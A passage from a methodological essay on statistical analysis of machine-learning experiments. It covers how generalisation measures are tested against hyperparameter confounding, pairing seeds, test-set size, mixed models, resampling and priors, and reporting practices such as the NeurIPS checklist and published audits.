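1. Choose one hyperparameter and group the models so that those in a group differ only in that hyperparameter.
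2. Compute τ between the measure and the gap within each group.
3. Average over the groups to get ψ for that hyperparameter.
4. Average ψ over all the hyperparameters to get Ψ.

The four corners of the invented table make a two-by-two grid:

| Learning rate | Strong decay | Weak decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 5.2% | 3, 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 7, 7.2% | 9, 7.0% |

In each row only weight decay changes, and the model with the larger norm has the lower error. τ is −1 in both rows, so ψ for weight decay is −1. In each column only the learning rate changes, and norm and error rise together, so ψ for the learning rate is +1. The averaged τ is Ψ = (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. The ordinary τ also includes the two diagonal pairs, where both hyperparameters change. Four of the six pairs are concordant, so the ordinary τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

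For the imaginary depth measure, the averaged τ is only 0.11. The averaged τ also uses far fewer comparisons, because only about 15,000 of the 2.4 million pairs of models in the full sweep differ in exactly one hyperparameter.

The table gives some of the results. Sharpness here is based on the smallest change to the weights that raises the training error to 10 per cent. The magnitude-aware version scales the change to the size of each weight. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network, then sums these products over all paths. The spectral measure depends on how much each layer can amplify its input.

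| Measure | ψ, learning rate | ψ, dropout | ψ, depth | Ordinary τ | Averaged τ (Ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.72 | −0.36 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Weight norm | 0.17 | −0.52 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Spectral measure | −0.67 | −0.76 | −0.91 | −0.54 | −0.43 |

Sharpness correlated best with the generalisation gap, while several norms that theory links to poor generalisation correlated negatively with it. Jiang and colleagues call the averaged τ only a small step towards identifying causes. Even when only the learning rate changes, it can affect both the measure and the gap.

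As a baseline, they ranked the values of each hyperparameter by conventional wisdom, for example that deeper networks and more dropout give smaller generalisation gaps. The seven rankings have ψ values from −0.06 for the optimiser to 0.97 for dropout, and average 0.59. A score that added up the seven ranks would therefore have an averaged τ of 0.59, higher than that of magnitude-aware sharpness, without using any information about the trained network.

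### Conditional mutual information

Jiang and colleagues' second test uses conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known. For each pair of models, let V_μ record which has the higher value of the measure and V_g which has the larger gap. Let U_S be the values of a chosen set S of hyperparameters in both models. The score is

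K = the minimum over S of I(V_μ; V_g | U_S) / H(V_g | U_S)

The numerator I is the information that the measure's order gives about the order of the gaps once the hyperparameters in S are known. The denominator H is the uncertainty about that order without the measure, so K lies between 0 and 1. The minimum is over all sets S of at most two hyperparameters.

A measure that depends only on depth and width adds no information once both are known, so it scores zero, as the number of parameters did. Magnitude-aware sharpness scored highest, at 0.054, while a random measure scored less than 0.001. The true gap plus random noise of five percentage points scored 0.050.

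The test ignores the direction of a relationship. In the nine-model example, the weight norm is perfectly informative once the learning rate is known, because it always puts the errors in reverse order. Because direction doesn't matter, the spectral measure scored fairly well (0.036) despite its negative correlations. Much of its information came from depth, since its score was about 0.2 or higher when any other single hyperparameter was known, but only 0.08 when depth was known.

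A score of zero is good evidence against a measure, but a high score does not show that the measure causes generalisation. The test assumes that hyperparameters affect generalisation only through measurable properties of the model. It also cannot hold all seven hyperparameters fixed, because with one run per configuration no variation would remain. The sum of seven ranks would probably pass, since knowing two hyperparameters still leaves it with information about the other five.

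### Failures behind an average

An average can also hide settings in which a measure fails. In the two-by-two grid, the averaged τ is zero because the weight norm is always right for one hyperparameter and always wrong for the other. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to summaries like those of Jiang and colleagues.

Dziugaite and colleagues instead compute a sign-error in each of many environments (sets of experimental conditions). The sign-error is the share of comparisons between two models in which the model with the higher measure has the smaller gap. Without ties it equals (1 − τ)/2, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. By this conversion, magnitude-aware sharpness in Jiang and colleagues' sweep had a sign-error of 24 per cent on average but 43 per cent when only dropout changed.

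Their main criterion is the robust sign-error, which is a measure's highest sign-error in any environment. By this criterion they found that "no measure is robust", although some measures had low sign-errors in about 90 per cent of environments.

The worst case is the right criterion for a theory meant to explain generalisation everywhere, because one clear failure refutes it. It is too strict for someone who wants a useful guide to model selection. It is also sensitive to noise, since the highest of many estimated error rates tends to be too high. Dziugaite and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding comparisons where noise could easily have changed the order.

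### Sharpness in recent studies

A 2026 study supports the view that a measure's usefulness depends on what differs between the models. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted or perturbed versions of its images. For one architecture, many measures were close to chance or worse at ranking models that differed only in learning rate, but were more reliable when only weight decay differed. Results also varied between architectures. Measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had an averaged τ of 0.36 with the gap on corrupted images for one architecture, but 0.04 and 0.09 for the other two.

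Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose one model from each of 26 sets. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the model with the smallest gap and 1 for the one with the largest. Average regret was 0.13 for a magnitude-aware sharpness measure, 0.18 for accuracy on ordinary validation images and 0.39 for a random choice. The 95 per cent intervals for the first two overlap heavily (0.08 to 0.19 and 0.11 to 0.26), so it is uncertain whether sharpness chooses better models than validation accuracy does.

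Even these intervals may be too narrow because, as the paper acknowledges, they ignore that the sets share architectures and training runs. The main analysis also excludes models above a training-loss threshold that the researchers had not fixed in advance. A small gap does not guarantee a good model, since a model can do about equally badly on training and test images.

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests sharpness together with a measure of complexity, such as the weight norm. If one model is both less sharp and less complex than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which that model has the larger gap instead, so a useless combination of measures would score about 50 per cent.

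The contradiction rate depended heavily on the size of the weight changes used to measure sharpness. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training by rescaling activations), sharpness paired with the weight norm had a contradiction rate of 49.5 per cent when measured with infinitesimal changes and 3.4 per cent with large ones.

Pooling different architectures made this combination less reliable. With large perturbations, its contradiction rate was between 3 and 6 per cent in each of four CIFAR-10 settings, but 30 per cent in a pool of models from four architectures. Weight norms are hard to compare between architectures, so a measure that works within each one can fail across them. Replacing the weight norm with the function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs, lowered the pooled rate to 2 per cent.

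This result needs checking because Cheng and colleagues define the gap by loss instead of error. Doubling a classifier's outputs leaves its answers unchanged but increases the loss on its confident mistakes. Larger outputs can therefore widen the loss gap without changing the number of mistakes. The contradiction rate also leaves out every pair in which one model is sharper and the other more complex, so a low rate does not mean that the two measures can rank all the models. None of the 16 combinations worked well for one architecture, a WideResNet without batch normalisation, where the lowest contradiction rate was 28 per cent.

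For language models, the relationship can reverse. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay with the optimiser AdamW. Across these runs, classical sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss.

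The learning rate is one possible explanation. In ordinary gradient descent, the largest curvature often hovers around 2 divided by the learning rate, so a tenfold higher rate gives roughly a tenth of the sharpness. If higher rates also made GPT-2 overfit more, sharpness and the gap would be negatively correlated even if neither influenced the other. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight, so the rule does not apply exactly. Computing the correlation separately at each learning rate would help test this explanation.

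Tuci and colleagues propose another measure, the sharpness dimension, which uses the whole range of curvatures and had more consistent positive correlations. However, its formula contains the learning rate, so it can change between learning rates even if the curvatures do not. In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, its averaged τ was similar to those of other measures, but its ordinary τ was the highest. This may be because it correctly captures the effect of changing the learning rate relative to that of changing the batch size, which the averaged τ cannot detect, or it may be due to confounding.

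### Choosing the version with the highest correlation

Many measures have an adjustable parameter, and a researcher who chooses it by looking at the correlation is running many tests and reporting the best. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, define sharpness by how unevenly the loss's curvature is spread over directions. A parameter α, called the order, controls how much weight the largest curvatures receive. They tried orders from a list of 37 values and plotted the one with the highest correlation with the gap.

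The paper describes no test of the chosen order on separate models. It repeats the analysis on two further collections, of 56 and 72 image models, but does not report fixing the order beforehand. The results therefore show that some order works well on each collection, but they don't establish that a reader could choose it in advance.

If the 37 versions were independent and uninformative, the best would typically have an absolute τ of about 0.22 over 56 models. Neighbouring orders give similar rankings, so the real effect of chance is probably smaller. Choosing the best version is therefore unlikely to explain a strong correlation by itself, but it could determine which of two measures comes out ahead when their correlations are close.

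The comparison is fairer to some competing measures than to others. For two existing sharpness measures, Zhang and colleagues also tried 13 perturbation sizes and kept the one with the highest correlation, but measures such as the weight norm have nothing to adjust. Their best evidence on this point is a comparison of fixed orders, in which 0.5 and 1.5 worked consistently across six combinations of architecture and data set. Those values came from the same experiments, so they still need to be tested on new ones.

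Zhang and colleagues' results may also be confounded, because they varied the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay but reported the ordinary τ. They also trained for a fixed number of epochs, which Jiang and colleagues had avoided, but scaled the learning rate with the batch size to make convergence more similar.

They also intervened by training networks with a penalty based on an approximation of their measure. Over five runs of a small network on CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 92.68 to 93.69 per cent. Two existing methods that penalise other kinds of sharpness reached 93.44 and 93.62 per cent. The experiment suggests that penalising sharpness helps, but it gives little reason to prefer their measure to the others.

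### What more models add

A large sweep has an advantage over a few seeds because it contains larger differences to predict. When Jiang and colleagues added noise of two percentage points to the true gaps, the noisy and true gaps still had an ordinary τ of 0.71. Test-set noise on 10,000 images is at most half a percentage point, so it would hardly affect such a ranking, although it can hide nearly all the real differences between converged seeds. A sweep can also show where a measure fails, which runs of a single configuration cannot.

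A large n makes the estimate of a confounded correlation more precise but does not remove the confounding. With 2,187 independent models, the standard error of τ under the null hypothesis is about 0.014. The hypothetical depth measure, with a τ of 0.362, would be about 25 standard errors from zero. Its p-value would correctly rule out chance, but the measure would still contain no information beyond the network's depth.

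The relevant sample size can also be much smaller than the number of models. If the claim is that a measure tracks generalisation whichever hyperparameter changes, the sample size is seven, the number of hyperparameters in the sweep. For magnitude-aware sharpness, ψ was positive for all seven, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.016. Among 40 measures unrelated to generalisation, 0.6 on average would have the same sign for all seven by chance, but at least four of the measures in the study did. This suggests that some of the relationships are not due to chance, although related measures tend to succeed or fail together.

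Using more models reduces the risk of selecting a measure whose correlation arose by chance, but not the risk of selecting one whose correlation comes from confounding. If the learning rate drives the gap, a researcher who picks the version of a measure with the highest correlation may pick the one that best tracks the learning rate. That version will also correlate well with the gap on new models from the same grid. A stricter test would use models that differ in a hyperparameter or architecture that played no part in choosing the measure.

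## Designs and analyses that get more from few runs

A hyperparameter sweep produces large differences in error but makes their causes hard to separate. Runs of a single configuration with different seeds avoid that confounding but hardly differ from one another. An experiment that changes only the predictor, and by a large amount, avoids both problems and often needs far fewer runs.

### Setting the predictor deliberately

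Suppose that error changes with the predictor x along a straight line, and that runs with the same x differ by a standard deviation of σ. The fitted slope then has

standard error = σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The researcher can rarely reduce σ much but can often choose the values of x. In 12 runs where x varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of squares is 11 × 0.01 = 0.11, and the standard error of the slope is 3.0σ. With six runs at −0.5 and six at +0.5, the sum of squares is 12 × 0.25 = 3, and the standard error is 0.58σ. The second standard error is about five times smaller, and matching it with chance variation alone would take about 300 runs.

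If the true slope is 0.4 percentage points of error per unit of x, and σ is 0.15 points, the expected correlation is 0.26 under chance variation and 0.80 under the two-level design. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the first takes about 116 runs and the second about 10. The slope is the same in both cases, so it is a better figure to report than the correlation, and a correlation from a deliberate design should not be compared with one across seeds. A predictor with a well-established effect can still be nearly useless for choosing between ordinary seeds, because it barely varies across them.

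Setting the predictor also supports a causal claim if nothing else changes with it. If all the runs at −0.5 finish before a software update and all the runs at +0.5 start after it, the update is a confounder. Krishnamachari recommends running the conditions in random order and including every condition in each block of similar runs, such as those on one machine or one day.

Testing a setting at only two levels cannot reveal curvature. Error is often lowest at an intermediate learning rate or weight decay. If the two levels lie on opposite sides of that minimum and have equal errors, the slope is zero even though the setting matters a great deal. Placing four runs at each end and four in the middle, instead of six at each end, increases the slope's standard error by 22 per cent but lets the researcher compare the middle with the ends.

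Many predictors cannot be set directly. A researcher who wants a flatter solution has to change something that influences sharpness, such as a penalty in the training loss, and the penalty may affect error in other ways. Changing the predictor by a second method helps to distinguish its effect on error from the other effects of each method. Suppose that stronger weight decay and a smaller initialisation both reduce the final weight norm by the same amount. If only weight decay lowers the error, the norm is probably not the cause.

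Researchers can also choose which models to use if they can measure the predictor before the most compute-intensive part of the experiment. Suppose a researcher has 25 pretrained models but only enough compute to fine-tune 12. If pretraining loss is normally distributed, the six models with the lowest loss and the six with the highest account for about nine-tenths of the sum of squared deviations in loss across all 25. Twelve models chosen at random would account for less than half on average. Choosing these extremes by the predictor alone does not bias the estimated slope, but it inflates the correlation.

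### Pairing runs by seed

In a two-level design, the researcher can use each seed once at each level and analyse the differences within pairs. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training video generators, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs:

variance = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × covariance) / n

If both levels have standard deviation σ and the paired results have correlation c, the variance of the mean difference over n pairs is 2σ²(1 − c)/n. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would. A negative correlation makes pairing worse than using separate seeds.

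When c is zero, pairing seeds leaves the variance unchanged but weakens a t test with few runs, because it reduces the degrees of freedom. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which tests pairing in an economic simulation, concludes that it does no harm when c is zero, but this is true only of the variance. Five pairs leave four degrees of freedom, compared with eight for two separate groups of five, so the critical value rises from 2.31 to 2.78. The paired interval is narrower only if c exceeds about 0.3, or about 0.6 with three pairs.

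A shared seed often fails to produce similar runs. It fixes the sequence of random numbers, but a changed configuration may use them differently. For example, adding dropout can use extra random numbers and so change the data order. Even with identical initial weights and data order, training amplifies small differences, as Summers and Dinneen found.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide data for checking whether pairing runs by seed helps. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, with a coin flip deciding whether each answer earned a reward. For one model, they used the same 32 seeds in two conditions, training on ordinary arithmetic questions in one and on random tokens after a mathematics instruction in the other. Across seeds, the final accuracies they list for the two conditions have a correlation of −0.10 (rough 95 per cent interval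 −0.44 to 0.25), so pairing by seed gave no detectable benefit in this comparison.

Pairing runs works better when they share something with a lasting influence on the result. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend training both methods on the same random split of the data and drawing a new split for each pair. This is sound advice if some splits are harder for both methods. They justify it by saying that the standard deviation of the difference is no larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, but that is true of any two quantities, so it does not show that pairing helps. Runs can also share a pretrained model. If 38 per cent of the variance in each method's results comes from the pretrained model, as on two of the MultiBERTs tasks, and that contribution is the same under both fine-tuning methods, starting both from the same models removes 38 per cent of the variance of the difference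 between them.

Pairing runs does not remove the limits of an exact test when there are only three seeds. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol that includes a sign-flip test. The test tries every combination of signs for the paired differences and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three pairs have eight combinations, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.25. The protocol therefore rejected every gain, including one of 1.03 points on a text task for which an unpaired t test gave p = 0.003.

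The protocol would also have rejected a gain of 50 points, so its verdicts contain no information about the methods, although Du presents them as a useful guard against exaggerated claims. Du's check for false positives is also uninformative, because it compared a configuration with itself on the same seeds and so every difference was exactly zero.

### More runs or a larger test set

For a correlation across seeds, the better purchase depends on the reliability R of test-set error, the share of its variance that reflects real differences. A test set k times as large raises it to

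new R = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Detecting a true correlation of 0.7 with a predictor measured without noise takes about 318 runs when R = 0.05, as for converged CIFAR-10 networks. Quadrupling the test set raises R to 0.17 and reduces the requirement to 90 runs. When R = 0.86, as for unstable fine-tuning, quadrupling the test set only reduces the requirement from 16 runs to 14. Testing a model on more images usually takes far less compute than training another model, so enlarging the test set is generally the better first step when R is low.

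If no more labelled data exist, repeated splitting can reduce the noise in a configuration's average error. Each run trains on a random part of the data and tests on the rest. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measure the benefit by how much larger a single test set would have to be to reduce test-set noise equally. On real data, 20 splits reduced this noise as much as a test set up to about 11 times as large. An earlier approximation implied that most of the benefit would come from the first five splits when a fifth of the data is used for testing.

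That gain does not apply to the differences between trained models, which only more runs can average out. The splits also overlap, so 20 splits do not provide 20 independent observations. The method suits averages better than correlations across seeds, because giving each run its own test images makes the test harder for some runs than others, and a predictor of model quality cannot explain that variation.

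### Analysing several configurations together

A researcher with a few seeds in each of several configurations can combine them without letting differences between configurations drive the result. The simplest method is a regression with a separate intercept for each configuration:

1. Subtract each configuration's mean predictor value from the values of its runs.
2. Do the same for the errors.
3. Fit one slope through the origin to all the resulting deviations.
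4. Test the slope with N − J − 1 degrees of freedom, for N runs in J configurations.

In the earlier example of nine models, this method with one intercept per learning rate gives a slope of −0.1 points of error per unit of weight norm, while an ordinary regression gives +0.29. The method assumes that the slope is the same in every group, and a configuration with only one run contributes nothing to the estimate. It also uses only the differences between seeds, so it is still limited by how reliable those differences are.

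A mixed-effects model treats the intercepts as random draws from a normal distribution:

error = a + uⱼ + b × predictor + noise

Here uⱼ is configuration j's departure from the average, and the model estimates the variance of these departures from the data. The model can also let the slope vary by configuration, which matters for a claim about new configurations. Because it also uses differences between configurations, it can be more precise than the regression with separate intercepts.

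Using that extra information brings back confounding if something, such as the learning rate, affects both the intercept and the predictor. Adding each configuration's mean predictor value as a second predictor separates the slope within configurations from the slope between them.

The model's main weakness is that it estimates the variance between configurations from only one value per configuration. With three configurations of five runs each and a true intraclass correlation of 0.3, the standard estimate of this variance is exactly zero about 27 per cent of the time. The model then treats all 15 runs as independent, which can make p-values far too small. With ten configurations, the estimate is zero less than 5 per cent of the time. For three or four configurations, fitting a separate intercept for each is safer. Krishnamachari suggests that students start by averaging the data up to the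 highest independent level, which is simpler still.

A permutation test that treats each configuration as a block needs no model of the noise. The researcher shuffles the errors only among runs of the same configuration and recomputes the average rank correlation. Three seeds in one configuration cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.33. With three such configurations there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements, and if the predictor ranks the seeds perfectly in all three, p = 2/216 = 0.009. The test requires the runs within a block to be interchangeable when the predictor is useless, which is true of seeds but not of successive checkpoints.

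### Resampling runs and test items together

An ordinary bootstrap over runs keeps the test set fixed, so its interval describes new seeds tested on the same examples. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap for conclusions that should also hold on new examples. The method covers three sources of uncertainty, namely the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the finite test set. For a correlation between a predictor and error, the same principle gives these steps:

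1. Draw pretrained models with replacement, keeping each model's predictor value with it.
2. Draw test examples with replacement, and use the same draw for every model.
3. Recompute each model's error on those examples, averaging over its fine-tuning runs.
4. Recompute the correlation.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam et al. applied their method to gender bias in how models decide whom a pronoun refers to. They report that the method can measure effects that studying a single model may miss.

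Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested two-way resampling on the correlation between automatic scores for text summaries and human ratings across summarisation systems. They repeatedly split the systems and the documents in half, computed a 95 per cent interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table shows how often it did for one automatic score.

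| Interval | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resample systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resample documents | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues prefer resampling both, because its results are closest to 95 per cent. But the correlation in the other half is itself a noisy estimate, so a correct 95 per cent interval for the true correlation should contain it only about 83 per cent of the time if the two estimates are equally noisy. By that standard, resampling both is about right on the first data set and too cautious on the other two, where the Fisher interval does well. Resampling only the documents is clearly inadequate on the first data set and probably on the others.

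Two-way resampling has a further drawback for training runs. Drawing new test examples adds test-set noise to errors that already contain it. If 95 per cent of the variance between seeds is test-set noise, the resampled correlations are on average about 28 per cent smaller than the observed one. The method therefore suits experiments with a few dozen runs and fairly reliable errors, but it does not solve the bootstrap's problems with five runs.

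Deutsch and colleagues also describe a permutation test suited to comparing two predictors on the same runs. The researcher standardises both predictors, swaps their values in randomly chosen runs, and recomputes the difference between their correlations with error. With five runs there are only 32 ways to swap, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

### What a prior adds to five runs

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which true correlations were plausible beforehand. On Fisher's z scale, the calculation is a weighted average. If the prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the estimate is

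posterior z = observed z × (n − 3) / (n − 3 + 1/s²)

The five invented runs from the first section had a correlation of 0.92, or z = 1.58. The table gives the result for three priors, and its last column gives the result if there were 50 runs with the same correlation.

| Prior SD on z scale | Prior 95% range for ρ | Estimate from 5 runs (95% interval) | Estimate from 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.53 to 0.53 | 0.24 (−0.29 to 0.65) | 0.86 |
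| 0.5 | −0.75 to 0.75 | 0.48 (−0.27 to 0.87) | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | −0.96 to 0.96 | 0.78 (−0.08 to 0.98) | 0.91 |

The choice of prior largely determines the result with five runs but hardly matters with 50. With five runs, the data have a weight of n − 3 = 2, while the narrowest prior has a weight of 1/0.3², or about 11. Even with the widest of the three priors, the interval includes zero, although the t test on these runs gave p = 0.027.

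Using a prior to pull the estimated correlation towards zero is often reasonable, because significant correlations from few runs tend to be larger than the true ones. But researchers should justify the amount of shrinkage, for example with the correlations found for similar predictors in earlier experiments. Published correlations are a poor source if researchers published mainly the significant ones. Researchers should also choose the prior before seeing the data and show how the estimate changes under other priors.

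### Exploring first, then testing on fresh seeds

Using fresh seeds to test a hypothesis that came from exploratory runs avoids a correction for the search, but it splits the budget. Suppose one of 20 independent predictors has a true correlation of 0.7 with error, the others are uncorrelated with it, and the budget is 30 runs. Testing all 20 on all 30 runs with a Bonferroni correction detects the real predictor about 93 per cent of the time. Using 15 runs to pick the strongest predictor and the other 15 to test it succeeds only about 66 per cent of the time, because the researcher sometimes picks the wrong predictor and the final test has fewer runs. Correcting for all the tests is therefore better when the researcher can list them beforehand, while splitting is worthwhile when the search is too flexible for the tests to be counted.

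The plan for the confirmatory test should be in writing and leave no choices open. Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents requires the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and the criteria for excluding data. For training runs, the exclusion criteria must cover runs that diverge. The plan also needs the predictor's exact definition, the checkpoint and the list of seeds.

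The study also needs a stopping rule. A researcher who tests after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has a false-positive rate of about 14 per cent. The simplest rule is to fix the number of runs in advance. A researcher who wants to be able to stop early can instead require p < 0.01 at each of the five tests, which keeps the overall rate below 5 per cent.

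### The random-reward study in practice

A large study by Mao and colleagues illustrates these choices. They asked whether a language model becomes better at learning from random rewards as its original training proceeds. Their main experiment used 37 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, 25 from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data. With random rewards, they ran the same eight seeds from every checkpoint, for a total of 296 runs.

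They treated the seeds as the independent units. For each seed, they averaged final accuracy over the checkpoints in each stage and took the difference between stages, which gave eight differences instead of 296 data points. Accuracy averaged 17.3 points higher from the mid-training checkpoints, and all eight differences were positive. The sign-flip test gave p = 2/2⁸ = 0.0078. This supports a claim about new seeds on these checkpoints. All the checkpoints come from one original training run, so a broader claim requires other models. Mao and colleagues examined two others, with fewer checkpoints.

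They grouped 290 exploratory tests into seven named families, such as comparisons between training inputs, and applied Holm's correction within each family. They also reported a correction over all 290 tests and disclosed that they had chosen these analyses after inspecting the results. The difference between the two training stages has a corrected p-value of 0.094 within its family of 12 tests.

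With eight pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, but Holm's first threshold for 12 tests is 0.0042, so no eight-pair result could have survived the correction if it had the smallest p-value of the 12. A ninth seed would have lowered the minimum to 0.0039, below that threshold. Six of the 12 tests had only two or four pairs, so they could not have reached even 0.05. If the researchers had excluded those six in advance because of their sample sizes, the corrected p-value for the difference between stages would have been 0.047. Excluding them now would be another choice based on the data, but the example shows why researchers should plan the family of tests and the number of seeds together.

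A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of unit matters. After an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs with three seeds, Mao and colleagues compared groups of four and eight, where group size is the number of answers the model generates per question. They ran both sizes with five new seeds at each of three checkpoints. Accuracy rose by more than ten points in 5 of 15 runs with the smaller groups and in none of 15 with the larger. Treating all 30 runs as independent would give p = 0.04, but using the five seeds as units gives p = 0.125. The exploratory sweep had found almost no difference between the two sizes, with success rates of 11.4 and 10.9 per cent, so the result based on seeds is easier to believe.

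The clearest finding came from 32 seeds. Training on random tokens changed accuracy by an average of 12.6 points, up or down, when the prompt included the mathematics instruction and template, and by 1.1 points when it did not. The change was larger with the instruction for every seed, and the difference remains significant by a wide margin after correction for all 290 tests. However, the experiment does not show that the instruction makes improvement more likely. Accuracy rose by more than ten points in four of the 32 runs with the instruction and in none without it (p = 0.125), and average accuracy fell slightly in both conditions.

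One experiment compared a late pretraining checkpoint with an early mid-training checkpoint, using six tests specified before the formal runs. In each of 16 matched sets, both checkpoints were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. Only one test was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When both checkpoints learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers, the mid-training checkpoint's accuracy changed more, whether up or down (corrected p = 0.044).

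When both checkpoints learned from the later checkpoint's answers, the later one gained 10.7 points more on average (bootstrap interval 3.3 to 19.0). But the planned sign test, which ignores the size of the differences, gave p = 0.21. Without a plan, a researcher could have reported the interval and omitted the test. Mao and colleagues report both and identify the sign test as the planned one. For a claim about average gains, a sign-flip test on the differences would have been better because it uses their sizes.

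## How correlation results are reported, and what a report needs

A reader can judge a correlation across a few runs only if the researcher reports how many runs were independent, how many relationships they examined and which test produced the p-value. Machine-learning conferences ask authors for some of this information, but their questions suit comparisons between methods better than they suit correlations.

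### What NeurIPS asks about statistical significance

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had authors complete a checklist about their papers since 2021. Some of the wording came from an earlier reproducibility checklist (NeurIPS, 2021). The rules were loose at first, and authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a reason, such as error bars needing too much compute (NeurIPS, 2022). According to *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the question about error bars grew into a longer set of statistical rules in 2023 and 2024.

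Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, reproduce a recent version. Authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state:

- the source of the variability, such as the initial weights or the split between training and test data
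- the method of calculation, such as a formula or a bootstrap
- the assumptions, such as normally distributed errors
- whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error

Another guideline is to avoid symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, which can happen with strong correlations. For the five invented runs with r = 0.92, the old approximate standard error is 0.078, so a bar of two standard errors would run from 0.76 to 1.07. The Fisher interval stays below 1 and extends much further down, to 0.20.

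The guidelines for this question do not cover the number of runs, what counts as an independent unit, the number of tests or whether the researcher chose the analysis in advance. A researcher could therefore correlate two quantities over 30 checkpoints of one training run, report p < 10⁻¹¹, name the test and its assumptions, and truthfully answer "yes". Under a separate question about limitations, authors should consider whether they used only a few runs.

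Some other checklists are stricter about reporting counts. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language processing conference, includes the same item for work such as hyperparameter searches. Neither list mentions the equivalent for a search over predictors, which would be the number of correlations computed.

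### The same evidence, different answers

Authors interpret the NeurIPS question differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning*, answered "yes" on the grounds that they had used three seeds and reported average accuracy, but an average does not show how much results differed between seeds. Santos and colleagues also averaged over three seeds, but they interpreted the guidelines better by answering "no" and stating that they had no error bars, intervals or tests.

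They also reported each method's best result over the three seeds. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so these results are useful only alongside the averages.

*Focal Reward* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, answers "yes" and reports error bars for most experiments. But the main results are averages over several evaluation runs, and the researchers did not repeat every training run with new seeds because of the cost. Error bars from repeated evaluation show how much one trained model's score varies, which can be far less than the variation between training runs. The paper discloses this limitation in its justification. By contrast, Eve and colleagues name the seed as the source of variability in their answer and give the method and coverage of their intervals.

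Recht accepts that checking whether a result is stable across runs is useful but objects to the growing list of rules. In another post, *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht argues for only one mandate, stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. For a small correlation study, openness would make much of a checklist unnecessary. With the predictor and error of every run, a reader can recompute the coefficient, the interval and any test in seconds. But the reader cannot tell from published data which runs the researcher discarded or which predictors they tried and never mentioned.

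### Audits of published papers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) listed how many runs several well-known reinforcement-learning papers based their results on. Most used five or fewer, and some reported only their best few runs.

Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* examined ten papers from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. Five were the most cited, and Trosten drew the other five at random from the 200 most cited. None gave a measure of uncertainty or a significance test for its results. The sample is tiny, and one person judged all ten papers. Even if all ten had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with up to 31 per cent of such papers reporting uncertainty.

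The largest of these audits concerns software defect prediction, which uses machine learning to find the parts of a program that probably contain bugs. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, drew a random sample of 101 papers published from 2019 to 2023, and two people read each one. They found that:

- 46 papers used significance tests, and 28 of those corrected for multiple testing
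- papers with tests typically had many of them, with a median of 24 and a maximum of 704
- 19 papers linked to their analysis code
- only one paper had none of the nine problems on the auditors' list, and there was no sign of improvement over the five years

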